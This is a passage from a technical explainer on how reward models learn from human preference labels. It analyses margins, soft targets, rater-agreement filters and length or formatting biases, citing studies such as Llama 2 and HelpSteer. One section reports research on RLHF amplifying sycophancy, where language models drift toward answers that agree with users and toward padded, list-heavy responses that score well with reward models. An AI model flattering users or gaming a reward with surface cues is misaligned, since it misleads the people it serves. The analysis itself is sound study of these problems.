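| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft target | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The soft target barely moves the slight pair, because a gap of 1 already predicts that 73% of people will prefer the chosen response, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10. If the model scored the chosen response higher by 3, a slight preference would pull the scores together with a strength of 0.20. Under the other losses, a slight preference pushes the scores apart however large the gap already is.

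Margins and weights differ most when the rater has a strong preference and the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. If the model scores the rejected response higher by 3 and the rater called the chosen response much better, the weighted loss pushes with a strength of 2.86, while the push from a margin can never exceed 1. Wang and colleagues also worry that the loss of 2.13 in the table, a heavy penalty for a pair the model has in the right order, could drive it away from correct predictions. But the push on that pair is in the right direction, so it could do harm only if widening the gap disturbed the scores of other pairs.

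### Llama 2's accuracy and margins

Meta's raters for the 2023 Llama 2 chat models had to choose one of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way. They tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest label to the weakest) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows how often each helpfulness reward model gave the higher score to the response the rater preferred.

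| Rater's label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins helped most on the clearest pairs. Touvron and colleagues conclude that large margins made the model worse on similar responses, but its accuracy there was only 0.2 points lower than with no margin and 0.7 points lower than with small margins. They held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing. Even if this test used all 14 batches, each model's overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, although comparing the models on the same pairs removes some of that noise.

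Even a perfect reward model would match Bradley-Terry raters on only 55% of pairs with a gap of 0.2, so the fall in accuracy from about 80% to 55% doesn't by itself mean that the reward model handled close pairs badly. Accuracy above 50% means that the raters' choices were partly predictable from the text, whether from quality or from a shared liking for longer answers.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. But close pairs made up a growing share of their data as the chat models improved and raters more often had to choose between two good responses. The share of "unsure" labels also rose considerably.

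As a side effect, margins pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to this kind of change, so a small gain in accuracy may not carry over to the language model.

### Comparing the losses on the same labels

Wang and colleagues compared the three losses that don't need soft targets by training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its Chat-Hard category pairs good responses with great ones, so it probably has more near-ties in quality than the ordinary chat category, which pairs bad responses with good ones.

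| Loss, trained from scratch | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 83.5 |

The weighted loss also scored highest when the researchers started from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores, with 93.7 against 93.0 for margins and 92.7 for the plain loss. They think it makes the best use of the strength labels. They also expect rater mistakes to affect it less, because raters make more mistakes on slight preferences.

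A lead of 1.2 points is weak evidence, because with 2,985 prompts each overall score has a standard error of at least 0.5 points. For every setting, the researchers also tested four saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the benchmark partly to select the models. When they used the same three losses in DPO, the resulting language models performed almost identically on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts with responses judged by GPT-4. The models scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with weights, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points.

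Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Skywork-Reward*. They tried several loss functions, focusing on the margin between preferred and rejected responses, and report that the plain Bradley-Terry loss consistently did best. Their data were very different, though. Of roughly 82,000 pairs, 73% came from a synthetic collection in which a reward model scored five responses to each prompt and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones were paired. This leaves few close pairs, and the scores aren't raters' reports of preference strength. The two results needn't conflict, since preference strength may add little when nearly every pair is clear.

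### What a soft target assumes

A soft target requires a number for each label. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Their method's one assumption, which they call unbiasedness, is that for any pair, the numbers averaged over raters equal the share of people who prefer response A. For instance, if 80% of people prefer A, the assumption holds if 60% of raters call A better (a target of 1) and 40% call a tie (0.5), since the average is 0.8.

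The assumption is about which response people choose, which may not be the better one. If 70% of people would pick the longer of two equally good responses, 0.7 is the unbiased target, but training on it still rewards length.

When the assumption holds, finer labels make the data less noisy without changing the average loss. If the true preference probability for a pair is 80%, a single binary vote is either 0 or 1, while a finer label of 0.75 is close to the true value. Liu, Pan and colleagues tested this with labels simulated from the scores of a large reward model. On RewardBench, a small Llama model scored 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five levels and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all four scores were between 93.3% and 93.8%.

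The simulation made the assumption true by design, so it shows how much good strength labels would help, but not whether people can supply them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they can. Two companies labelled different parts of this dataset on the same six-point scale. Raters from one, who judged responses to general, scientific and coding prompts, mostly chose "better" in one direction or the other. Raters from the other, who judged responses to prompts in languages other than English, clustered around the slight preferences. The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. If the first explanation is right, the same words stood for different strengths at the two companies, and a fixed target of 75%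 would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Raters may find it easier to compare two preferences than to place one on a scale. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, build a margin from such comparisons. A labeller sees two pairs, each with its winner, and picks the pair whose winner is further ahead. The current reward gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

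$$-\log\sigma\big(d_{\text{strong}} - d_{\text{weak}}\big).$$

The researchers treat $d_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number during training so that the model cannot lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also keep the margin between zero and a set maximum, because unlimited margins made training unstable.

They tested the idea with DPO on UltraFeedback, using its score differences to rank preferences by strength. In the iterative version, they paired every preference with two weaker ones, so weak and strong preferences had equal influence. In the random version, they drew two preferences and trained on the stronger. This uses a preference stronger than 90% of the others nine times as often as one stronger than 10%. The table compares both versions with DPO variants that used the score differences directly. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model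 scored the trained model's answer above ordinary DPO's.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The iterative version was much more accurate, mainly because it matched more of the labels on close pairs, but it did worse on clear pairs and its answers won less often than the random version's. Chittepu and colleagues think that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences. The random version's success can't come only from giving weak preferences less influence, because the weighted loss also does that and had the lowest win rate. The judge may also have affected these results, since it was itself trained on UltraFeedback.

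In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences, and the random version won 62.2% of the time, while score-based margins won 56.9%. Neither test used human raters. A person doing this task would have to read up to four responses, and when both preferences are slight, it is hard to decide which is stronger. A rater who falls back on length could do so here too, by choosing the pair with the bigger difference in length.

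### Filtering out disagreement

Some developers leave out weak preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that Meta's team collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3, but merged the top two levels and discarded the other two. Wang and colleagues filtered out disagreement by dropping the 10% of pairs whose three closest labels were more than two points apart. They also dropped the 22% whose labels averaged zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

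They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which in essence is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between two raters on the same pair}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}.$$

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 for the three closest labels after the first filter, and 0.878 after pairs with an average of zero were also removed. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

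Removing the pairs with the most disagreement necessarily raises measured agreement. Suppose three raters label every pair by rolling a die, with one face for each of the six labels. Their kappa is 0. Removing the pairs on which they differ by more than two points raises it to 0.83, and removing those that average zero raises it to 0.86. These values are nearly as high as the real figures, even though the labels contain no information about the responses.

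The human labels were clearly much better than random labels, which would fail the first filter on 72% of pairs. The raters' agreement was well above chance before any filtering, so the unfiltered value of 0.489 is more informative than the final 0.878. Even the 10% figure depends on how many people judged each pair. With five raters, at least three must favour the same response, so every pair passes this filter, however much the raters disagree.

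Raters can also agree on the wrong answer. In the Paris pair with the wrong date, three raters might miss the error and mark the longer answer as slightly better, while a fourth looks up the date and marks the short answer as much better, as the guidelines require when only one answer is correct. The filter would then discard the fourth label as an outlier and keep the three that favor the incorrect answer.

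Testing whether filtering makes labels more valid requires a standard that doesn't come from the same raters, and RewardBench is a rough one. Wang and colleagues' reward models trained with the weighted loss scored 93.7 with the filters, 92.7 when the pairs with wide disagreement were put back, and 92.3 when all the labels were also averaged instead of the closest three. This is better evidence for the filters than the rise in kappa, although it is subject to the same selection of saved models. It also provides little evidence about near-ties, because all three versions excluded the 22% of pairs with a zero average.

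Wang, Zeng and colleagues applied similar filters to HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 40,476 pairs, but were stricter about invalid responses. They removed a pair if even one rater judged that neither response was valid. They again excluded pairs with an average preference of zero from training. They argue that RewardBench could no longer separate the best models, partly because top scores exceeded 95% and partly because some of its better and worse answers differed in irrelevant ways, such as how a mathematical result was formatted. A reward model could therefore do well on those items by following a surface cue.

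The reported kappa is 0.890 overall, 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. Kappa divides disagreement by the spread of the labels, and the general raters used the strong labels more often, so the lower multilingual kappa doesn't show that the multilingual raters disagreed more. The kappas and published spreads imply an average squared difference between two raters of roughly 0.87 for general prompts and 0.83 for multilingual ones.

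### When a slight preference comes from a surface cue

Many slight preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference concern surface features, because the guidelines allow that label when responses differ only in minor points of formatting or clarity. Giving these preferences a margin of 1 and the choice between a right and a wrong answer a margin of 3 puts both on the same scale.

The effect of a lower weight depends on how raters arrived at the label. Two hypothetical raters judge pairs of equal quality in which one response is longer, and both pick the longer response 64% of the time. The first is the rater from the indecision model, who goes by length only when undecided, while the second always gives length a weight of 0.57. Both call a preference slight when the perceived gap is between −1 and 1, the range in which the first rater is undecided, and otherwise say "much better". The table shows the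 length bonus that a reward model learns from each rater.

| Use of the strength label | Length only when undecided | Constant cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 1.56 | 2.02 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Soft targets of 75% and 100% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Slight preferences dropped | 0 | 0.83 |

Each method changes the overall size of reward gaps, so the fairest comparison is between the two raters in the same row. The first rater's bonus is about three quarters of the second's with margins, about half with soft targets and about two fifths with weights. All three methods reduce the error relative to a cue that acts on every pair, but none removes it. Dropping the slight preferences removes it, because the first rater's strong preferences don't depend on length.

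For the second rater, dropping the slight preferences makes the bonus larger, because the longer response wins only 56% of them but 70% of the strong ones. The strong labels contain more of the bias, even though they look more trustworthy. Something similar may happen with real raters, since headings and length were the best predictors of the clear preferences in the memory study.

Developers could check which case they face by training one reward model with the slight preferences and one without, then comparing the scores each gives to a short and a long version of the same correct answer. If removing the slight preferences shrinks the longer version's advantage, they were its main source, but if the advantage grows, length was influencing the strong preferences too. Keeping only strong preferences also widens score gaps in general, so developers would need to correct for this, for example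 by dividing the length bonus by the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer.

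## What a change of rule does to the learned reward

Suppose raters go by length only when they can't separate two responses on quality. The reward model can't learn to use length only to break ties, because it scores one response at a time, with no information about how close the other is in quality. It has to attach some value to length, and that value affects every score, even when raters could separate the two responses on quality.

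### A tiebreaker becomes a bonus on every pair

The invented raters from the four accounts show how large the effect can be. Half of their pairs are exact ties. The other half have a quality gap of 3, and in half of those the better response is the longer one. A simple Bradley-Terry reward model takes as inputs the quality gap $q$ and an indicator $L$ of which response is longer, and predicts that raters pick A with probability $\sigma(bq + cL)$. The table gives the best-fitting weights $b$ and $c$, and its last column shows how much worse a longer response can be and still score higher than a shorter one.

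| Account | Quality weight $b$ | Length weight $c$ | Quality a longer response can lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger noise | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Constant cue | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rule switch | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Raters who switch rules produce nearly the same reward model as raters who give length a constant weight, even though the switching raters ignore length on every clear pair. On those pairs, they pick the better response 95.3% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, but the model fitted to their choices predicts 97.0% when it is longer and 93.5% when it is shorter. Purely random noise in raters' choices produces a model with no length weight.

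A more flexible reward model couldn't fit the switching raters either, because no set of rewards can match all their choices. Suppose a good and a poor response each have a long and a short version. The raters' choices imply that the long version beats the short one by 0.47 at either level of quality, and that the short good response beats the long poor one by 3. The long good response should therefore beat the short poor one by 0.47 + 3 + 0.47 = 3.94, but their choices imply a gap of only 3.

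The compromise depends on how many close pairs the dataset contains. The switching raters produce a length weight of 0.18 if 10% of the pairs are close and 0.46 if 90% are. With a constant cue, the weight is 0.40 in every mix. So under a rule switch, the bonus for length would grow as language models improve and more comparisons become close. Touvron and colleagues saw more comparisons become close while collecting data for Llama 2.

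The bonus also applies to responses unlike those that raters compared. Suppose the longer response in each training pair was 100 words longer, and the reward model learns a steady bonus of 0.4 per 100 words. A response with 500 extra words then gains 2.0, enough to outscore one whose quality is higher by 1.9, even though no rater expressed that preference. A neural network may not extrapolate linearly, but the comparisons would not train it to limit the bonus.

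Reinforcement learning then enlarges the preference. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the policy that maximises the training objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The raters chose the long answer over a short one of the same quality 61.6% of the time. If the starting model is equally likely to write either, a bonus of 0.4 for the long one makes it 60% likely at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$.

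*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same mechanism for responses that agree with the user, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise its result, the direction of drift depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward among the starting model's responses. For a yes-or-no feature, the drift is towards the feature if responses with it have a higher average reward than responses without it. Applied to length, this means that if the starting model's long answers are worse than its short ones by more than 0.39 on average, the fitted reward initially pushes the model towards shorter answers despite the length bonus.

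### What each remedy does to the length weight

Developers who see only the fitted weight of 0.40 can't tell which kind of rater produced it, and the remedies work differently for the two kinds. The next table gives the length weight after each remedy in the same example.

| Remedy | Constant noise | Constant cue | Rule switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drop the exact ties | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
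| Let raters call ties | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Label every pair of equal quality a tie | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Discard wins for longer responses until both sides win equally often | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Fit a separate score for length, then leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping near-ties removes the whole bonus under a rule switch but none of it under a constant cue. This assumes that the developer identifies near-ties by an independent measure of quality, not by the raters' strength labels. Exact ties contain no information about quality, so dropping them loses nothing here, but real near-ties include small differences in quality that a developer may want the model to learn.

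The two rows on ties differ in who decides what counts as a tie. In the first, the raters decide. A tie button then removes the votes that switching raters would have cast on length, but it doesn't remove a constant length cue, and a loss with a Rao-Kupper tie outcome still recovers that cue's weight of 0.40. In the second, someone judges quality without regard to length and labels every pair of equal quality a tie, which counts as half a vote for each side. These labels lower the length bonus under both accounts, because the two scores in such a pair differ only because of length.

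Whether a lower weight is an improvement depends on what people want. If they value the extra length, because an explanation with an example is more useful to them, then 0.40 is the correct weight under the constant cue and lowering it to 0.06 is an error. The labels can't show whether they do, and asking raters afterwards why they chose may not show it either, because few participants in the choice-blindness experiment noticed that their answers had been swapped.

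In the example, longer responses win about 56% of all comparisons under either account. Balancing the labels by discarding some of those wins lowers the overall figure to 50%, but longer responses still win more than half of the ties, so the reward model still learns a bonus for length.

### How much harm a small modelling error can do

The Bradley-Terry model matches the switching raters' behaviour exactly on clear pairs and misses it by under 12 percentage points on exact ties. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines theoretically whether such small errors matter. The paper concerns demonstrations, in which an algorithm infers from a person's actions which reward they were pursuing, but much of the reasoning applies to comparisons.

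The paper proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that when the range of actions is continuous, there is always some possible human who behaves almost exactly as the algorithm assumes in every situation but leads it to a badly wrong reward. The proof constructs this human by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

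The optimistic result limits the damage if the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, which means that it curves downwards at least as fast as some constant $c_0$. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c_0} \times \text{average divergence between the real and the assumed human},$$

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

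The same argument applies to the fitted reward in the worked example. The average divergence between the switching raters and raters who judge quality alone is 0.013. The curvature of the average log-likelihood is about 0.13, so the weights can be wrong by up to 0.45 in total, and the actual error is 0.40. A divergence that few developers would notice is therefore enough for a longer response to get a higher reward than one that is better by 0.39.

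The pessimistic construction doesn't apply directly, because a rater choosing between two responses has no continuous range of actions. But a related problem can arise when one response is clearly better. If raters pick the better response 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the implied reward gap rises by 2.3, although their behaviour has barely changed.

Hong and colleagues also simulated biased players in small grid worlds and a lunar landing game, and collected real landings from ten people. More accurate models of the player led to more accurate rewards throughout. The researchers inferred only a single number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, so the results are weak evidence about a neural network whose reward could depend on any feature of a text. Hong and colleagues also point out that they can't bound how badly a system will perform when it optimises a slightly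 wrong reward, since some environments magnify small errors. Reinforcement learning on a reward model may also magnify them.

### From a slight imbalance to long answers

The best-known evidence of this magnification is several years old. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and then language models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. People had labelled only one of these, WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions. The labels for Stack came from votes on a technical forum, and those for RLCD came from prompting a model to write good and bad answers.

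| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the labels were modestly imbalanced and the learned reward closely tracked length. Reinforcement learning increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When answers of similar length were compared before and after training, only about 2% of the gain in reward remained, which suggests that nearly all of it came from length. The 2% is a rough estimate because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and 15% of the gain remained.

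The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers.

The correlation of 0.72 doesn't prove that the reward model gave more weight to length than the raters did. Singhal and colleagues calculated it among eight answers from one model to the same prompt. If those answers differ little in quality, or the reward model can't distinguish their quality, even a small length weight will account for most of the variation in reward. The reward model agreed with held-out labels only 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer, so it had learned little besides length. The raters' 55.7% is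 also almost exactly what the worked example gives under either a rule switch or a constant cue, so it can't show which one produced their labels.

Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, the final model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the model trained on unbalanced data 57% of the time. Reward models can evidently learn something besides length when the data contain a clear enough alternative.

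### A few hundred formatted pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) controlled how much bias the labels contained, which Singhal and colleagues had not done. Zhang and Xiong's team started with UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 and removed those containing lists or bold text. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always labeled as preferred. They tested each reward model on 200 other pairs that differed only in formatting.

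| Added pairs, as a share of the data | List preferred | Bold text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The original collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 comparisons and 0.70% at most about 500. It makes sense that so few comparisons can have a large effect when the responses in each pair have identical content. The reward model can only use formatting to fit these labels, and the rest of the data contained no evidence against doing so.

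A reward model would also learn a surface cue from near-ties that raters settle by that cue, but more slowly. In the worked example, the longer response wins 61.6% of ties, not 100%, so the average training update per pair is less than a quarter as large at the start and falls to zero once the bonus for the longer response reaches 0.47. Real near-ties also differ in wording and content, which gives the reward model other features to learn from. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive reward models are to one-sided labels on tied pairs, but does not measure how one-sided human labels are.

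When Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models for training, the language models wrote more lists and bold text. The increase was larger when training repeatedly sampled and scored new responses from the current model than when it used one fixed set. Repeated sampling keeps producing responses that exploit the bias. Formatting also increased under the reward model trained without any formatted pairs, so removing those pairs didn't fully solve the problem.

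Deleting formatted pairs also had a large downside. In a separate test, it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. Their sum was trained to fit the labels, while a penalty kept the quality output uncorrelated with the amount of formatting. The best version applied the penalty only to batches with formatting. It cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53% and for bold text from 89% to 50.5%, with Chat-Hard accuracy at 72.8%. This method is the last remedy in the earlier table, and it has the same drawback of discarding a preference for formatting even when the formatting helps, as when readers find a numbered recipe easier to follow.

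### Reward models compared with people

To judge whether a reward model overvalues a cue, researchers need to know how much people value it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the same pairs to people and to models. They used a language model to rewrite answers with more length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They also rewrote the originals, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature and could call a tie.

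On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The four reward models tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the structured version 89.5% of the time. People liked structure about as much as the models did, so people and models disagreed least about structure. They disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, on more than half of the pairs.

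Across all five features, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' counting method inflates this figure. Their formula codes the human judgment as 1 if the majority preferred the rewritten response and 0 otherwise, so a pair that most people called a tie is coded as 0. On such a pair, a reward model is counted as conflicting with the majority if it scores the rewritten response even slightly higher than the other response, and as agreeing if it scores it slightly lower.

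The human results suggest that people don't automatically use a surface cue to choose between answers with the same content. But the rewriting may have made some answers worse, as padding and vague claims usually do, and participants had to justify every choice in writing. Raters who are forced to choose but don't have to explain why may behave differently.

The researchers trace the models' preferences to their training data, where a structured response beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time and a response with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. They describe these labels as human preferences, but the data come from the Skywork collection, which originally consisted mostly of synthetic pairs ranked by a reward model. The comparison is convincing evidence that reward models can value these features more than people do, but much weaker evidence that they exaggerate a bias that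 raters introduced.

Their remedy adds training pairs in which the losing response has more of the unwanted feature. It lowered the average conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Conflict fell for vagueness, jargon and length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The structure result matches the prediction in the table of remedies for a cue that people value. The original models already matched human preferences on structure, so training them to score lists lower made them less accurate.

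### Error models that treat each pair differently

The remedies so far change the labels or the reward. Another approach keeps both and changes the model of the rater, so that some labels count as less reliable than others. When raters switch rules, such a model helps only if it can represent errors that favour one side.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a rater first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that some outside cause, such as distraction or tampering, then flips the label with probability $\varepsilon$. If $p$ is the chance of preferring A before any flip, the chance that the label favours A is

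$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

A small model predicts each pair's flip probability from the average length of the two responses, the size of the difference in length, and similar measures based on the language model's probabilities and rewards. Training alternates between updating this small model and updating the language model. A label with a flip probability of 0.5 has no effect, and one with a higher probability pushes the rewards in the opposite direction.

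All these measures stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the model can learn that a pair is error-prone but not that the errors favour the longer response. At an exact tie, $p$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5 whatever the flip probability. To match the switching raters' 61.6%, the reward has to give the longer response a bonus of 0.47 if the flip probability on ties is zero and 0.81 if it is 20%, so correcting for random flips on near-ties would make the reward's length bias worse.

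The same formula could represent a rule switch if the flip probability depended on which response the rater first preferred. A rater who goes by length on half of all ties, and picks the longer response in 73% of those cases, is equivalent to one whose label flips with probability 37% when the shorter response seemed better and 13% when the longer one did. Xu and colleagues chose features without a direction because the order of a mislabelled pair is weak evidence of which response was intended.

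Their experiments also exclude near-ties. Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, they removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less. They then simulated errors with a model built on the same kinds of features as their method uses, and flipped every label to which it gave an error probability above 0.8. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO with a small language model identified the preferred response 51.9% of the time and their method 70.8%. The method works well when errors follow the assumed pattern. With no added flips, it scored 73.1% against 68.2% for DPO, although its win rate was no higher.

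Other methods vary how rational they assume the rater to be. They multiply the reward gap by a rationality parameter, the $k$ of the larger-noise account. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that assuming too much rationality can badly harm the learned reward, and that fitting the parameter to data helps even if people have systematic biases. In a reward model trained only on comparisons, using a single value of the parameter for all pairs makes little difference, because it only rescales the rewards.

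Lowering $k$ on near-ties does change the learned reward, but often in the wrong direction. Suppose a developer assumes $k = 0.5$ on the exact ties in the worked example and $k = 1$ on the clear pairs. If the larger-noise account is true, this recovers the correct length weight of 0.40. With switching raters, the fitted weight rises from 0.40 to 0.56, and with a constant cue it rises from 0.40 to 0.64. It rises because a very noisy rater would need a stronger preference for length to produce the same 61.6%.

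Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, avoid this by setting $k$ according to the response that the rater chose. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and the method sets

$$k = \sigma\big(a\,(t - D)\big).$$

On the larger of their two datasets, $a$ was 30 and the threshold $t$ was 0.4. A choice with $D = 0.3$ gets a $k$ of 0.95 and one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.05, so the method works almost like a filter. If three of four labels favour a biased answer with $D = 0.5$ and one favours the correct answer with $D = 0.3$, the ordinary loss gives a gap of 1.1 in favour of the biased answer. The adjusted loss gives a gap of 2.6 in favour of the correct one.

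The experiments used this three-to-one ratio. Every question had a correct answer and a biased one, and the researchers generated the labels themselves. The language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before training, 1.8% after ordinary training, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted loss. In a smaller test, they let $k$ depend only on the question, so that both answers got the same value. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than the 9.9% from ordinary training, but rose to 54.6% when $k$ depended on the chosen response. This fits the calculation for near-ties, in which trusting a close or difficult pair less doesn't correct errors that are mostly in the same direction.

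The adjusted loss doesn't describe how a rater chooses, however, because its probabilities for the two choices don't have to add up to 100%. If A is ahead by 1, with $k = 0.05$ for choosing A and 0.95 for choosing B, they are 51% and 28%. The method can counteract a rule switch, but only because the judge supplies information about which choices are wrong. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by a point or less for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

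Horter and colleagues could rely on questions with known answers. But when a rater prefers the longer of two good answers, the judge gets the same label whether the rater wanted the extra detail or gave up and chose by length. If the judge marks down every choice of a longer response, it imposes a penalty on length that the rater may not want.

A developer could also put the rule-switch formula into the loss, with the learned reward gap in place of $q$, and let the chance of going by length depend on an independent measure of how close the pair is. In the worked example, this loss can attribute the length votes to the formula's length term and leave the reward with no length bonus. With only ties to fit, the loss would fit raters with a constant cue equally well, and would wrongly remove from the reward a length preference that they apply to every pair. Only clear pairs can distinguish these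 raters from those who switch rules, and a developer would need nearly 600 clear pairs before the constant cue's effect was twice its standard error.
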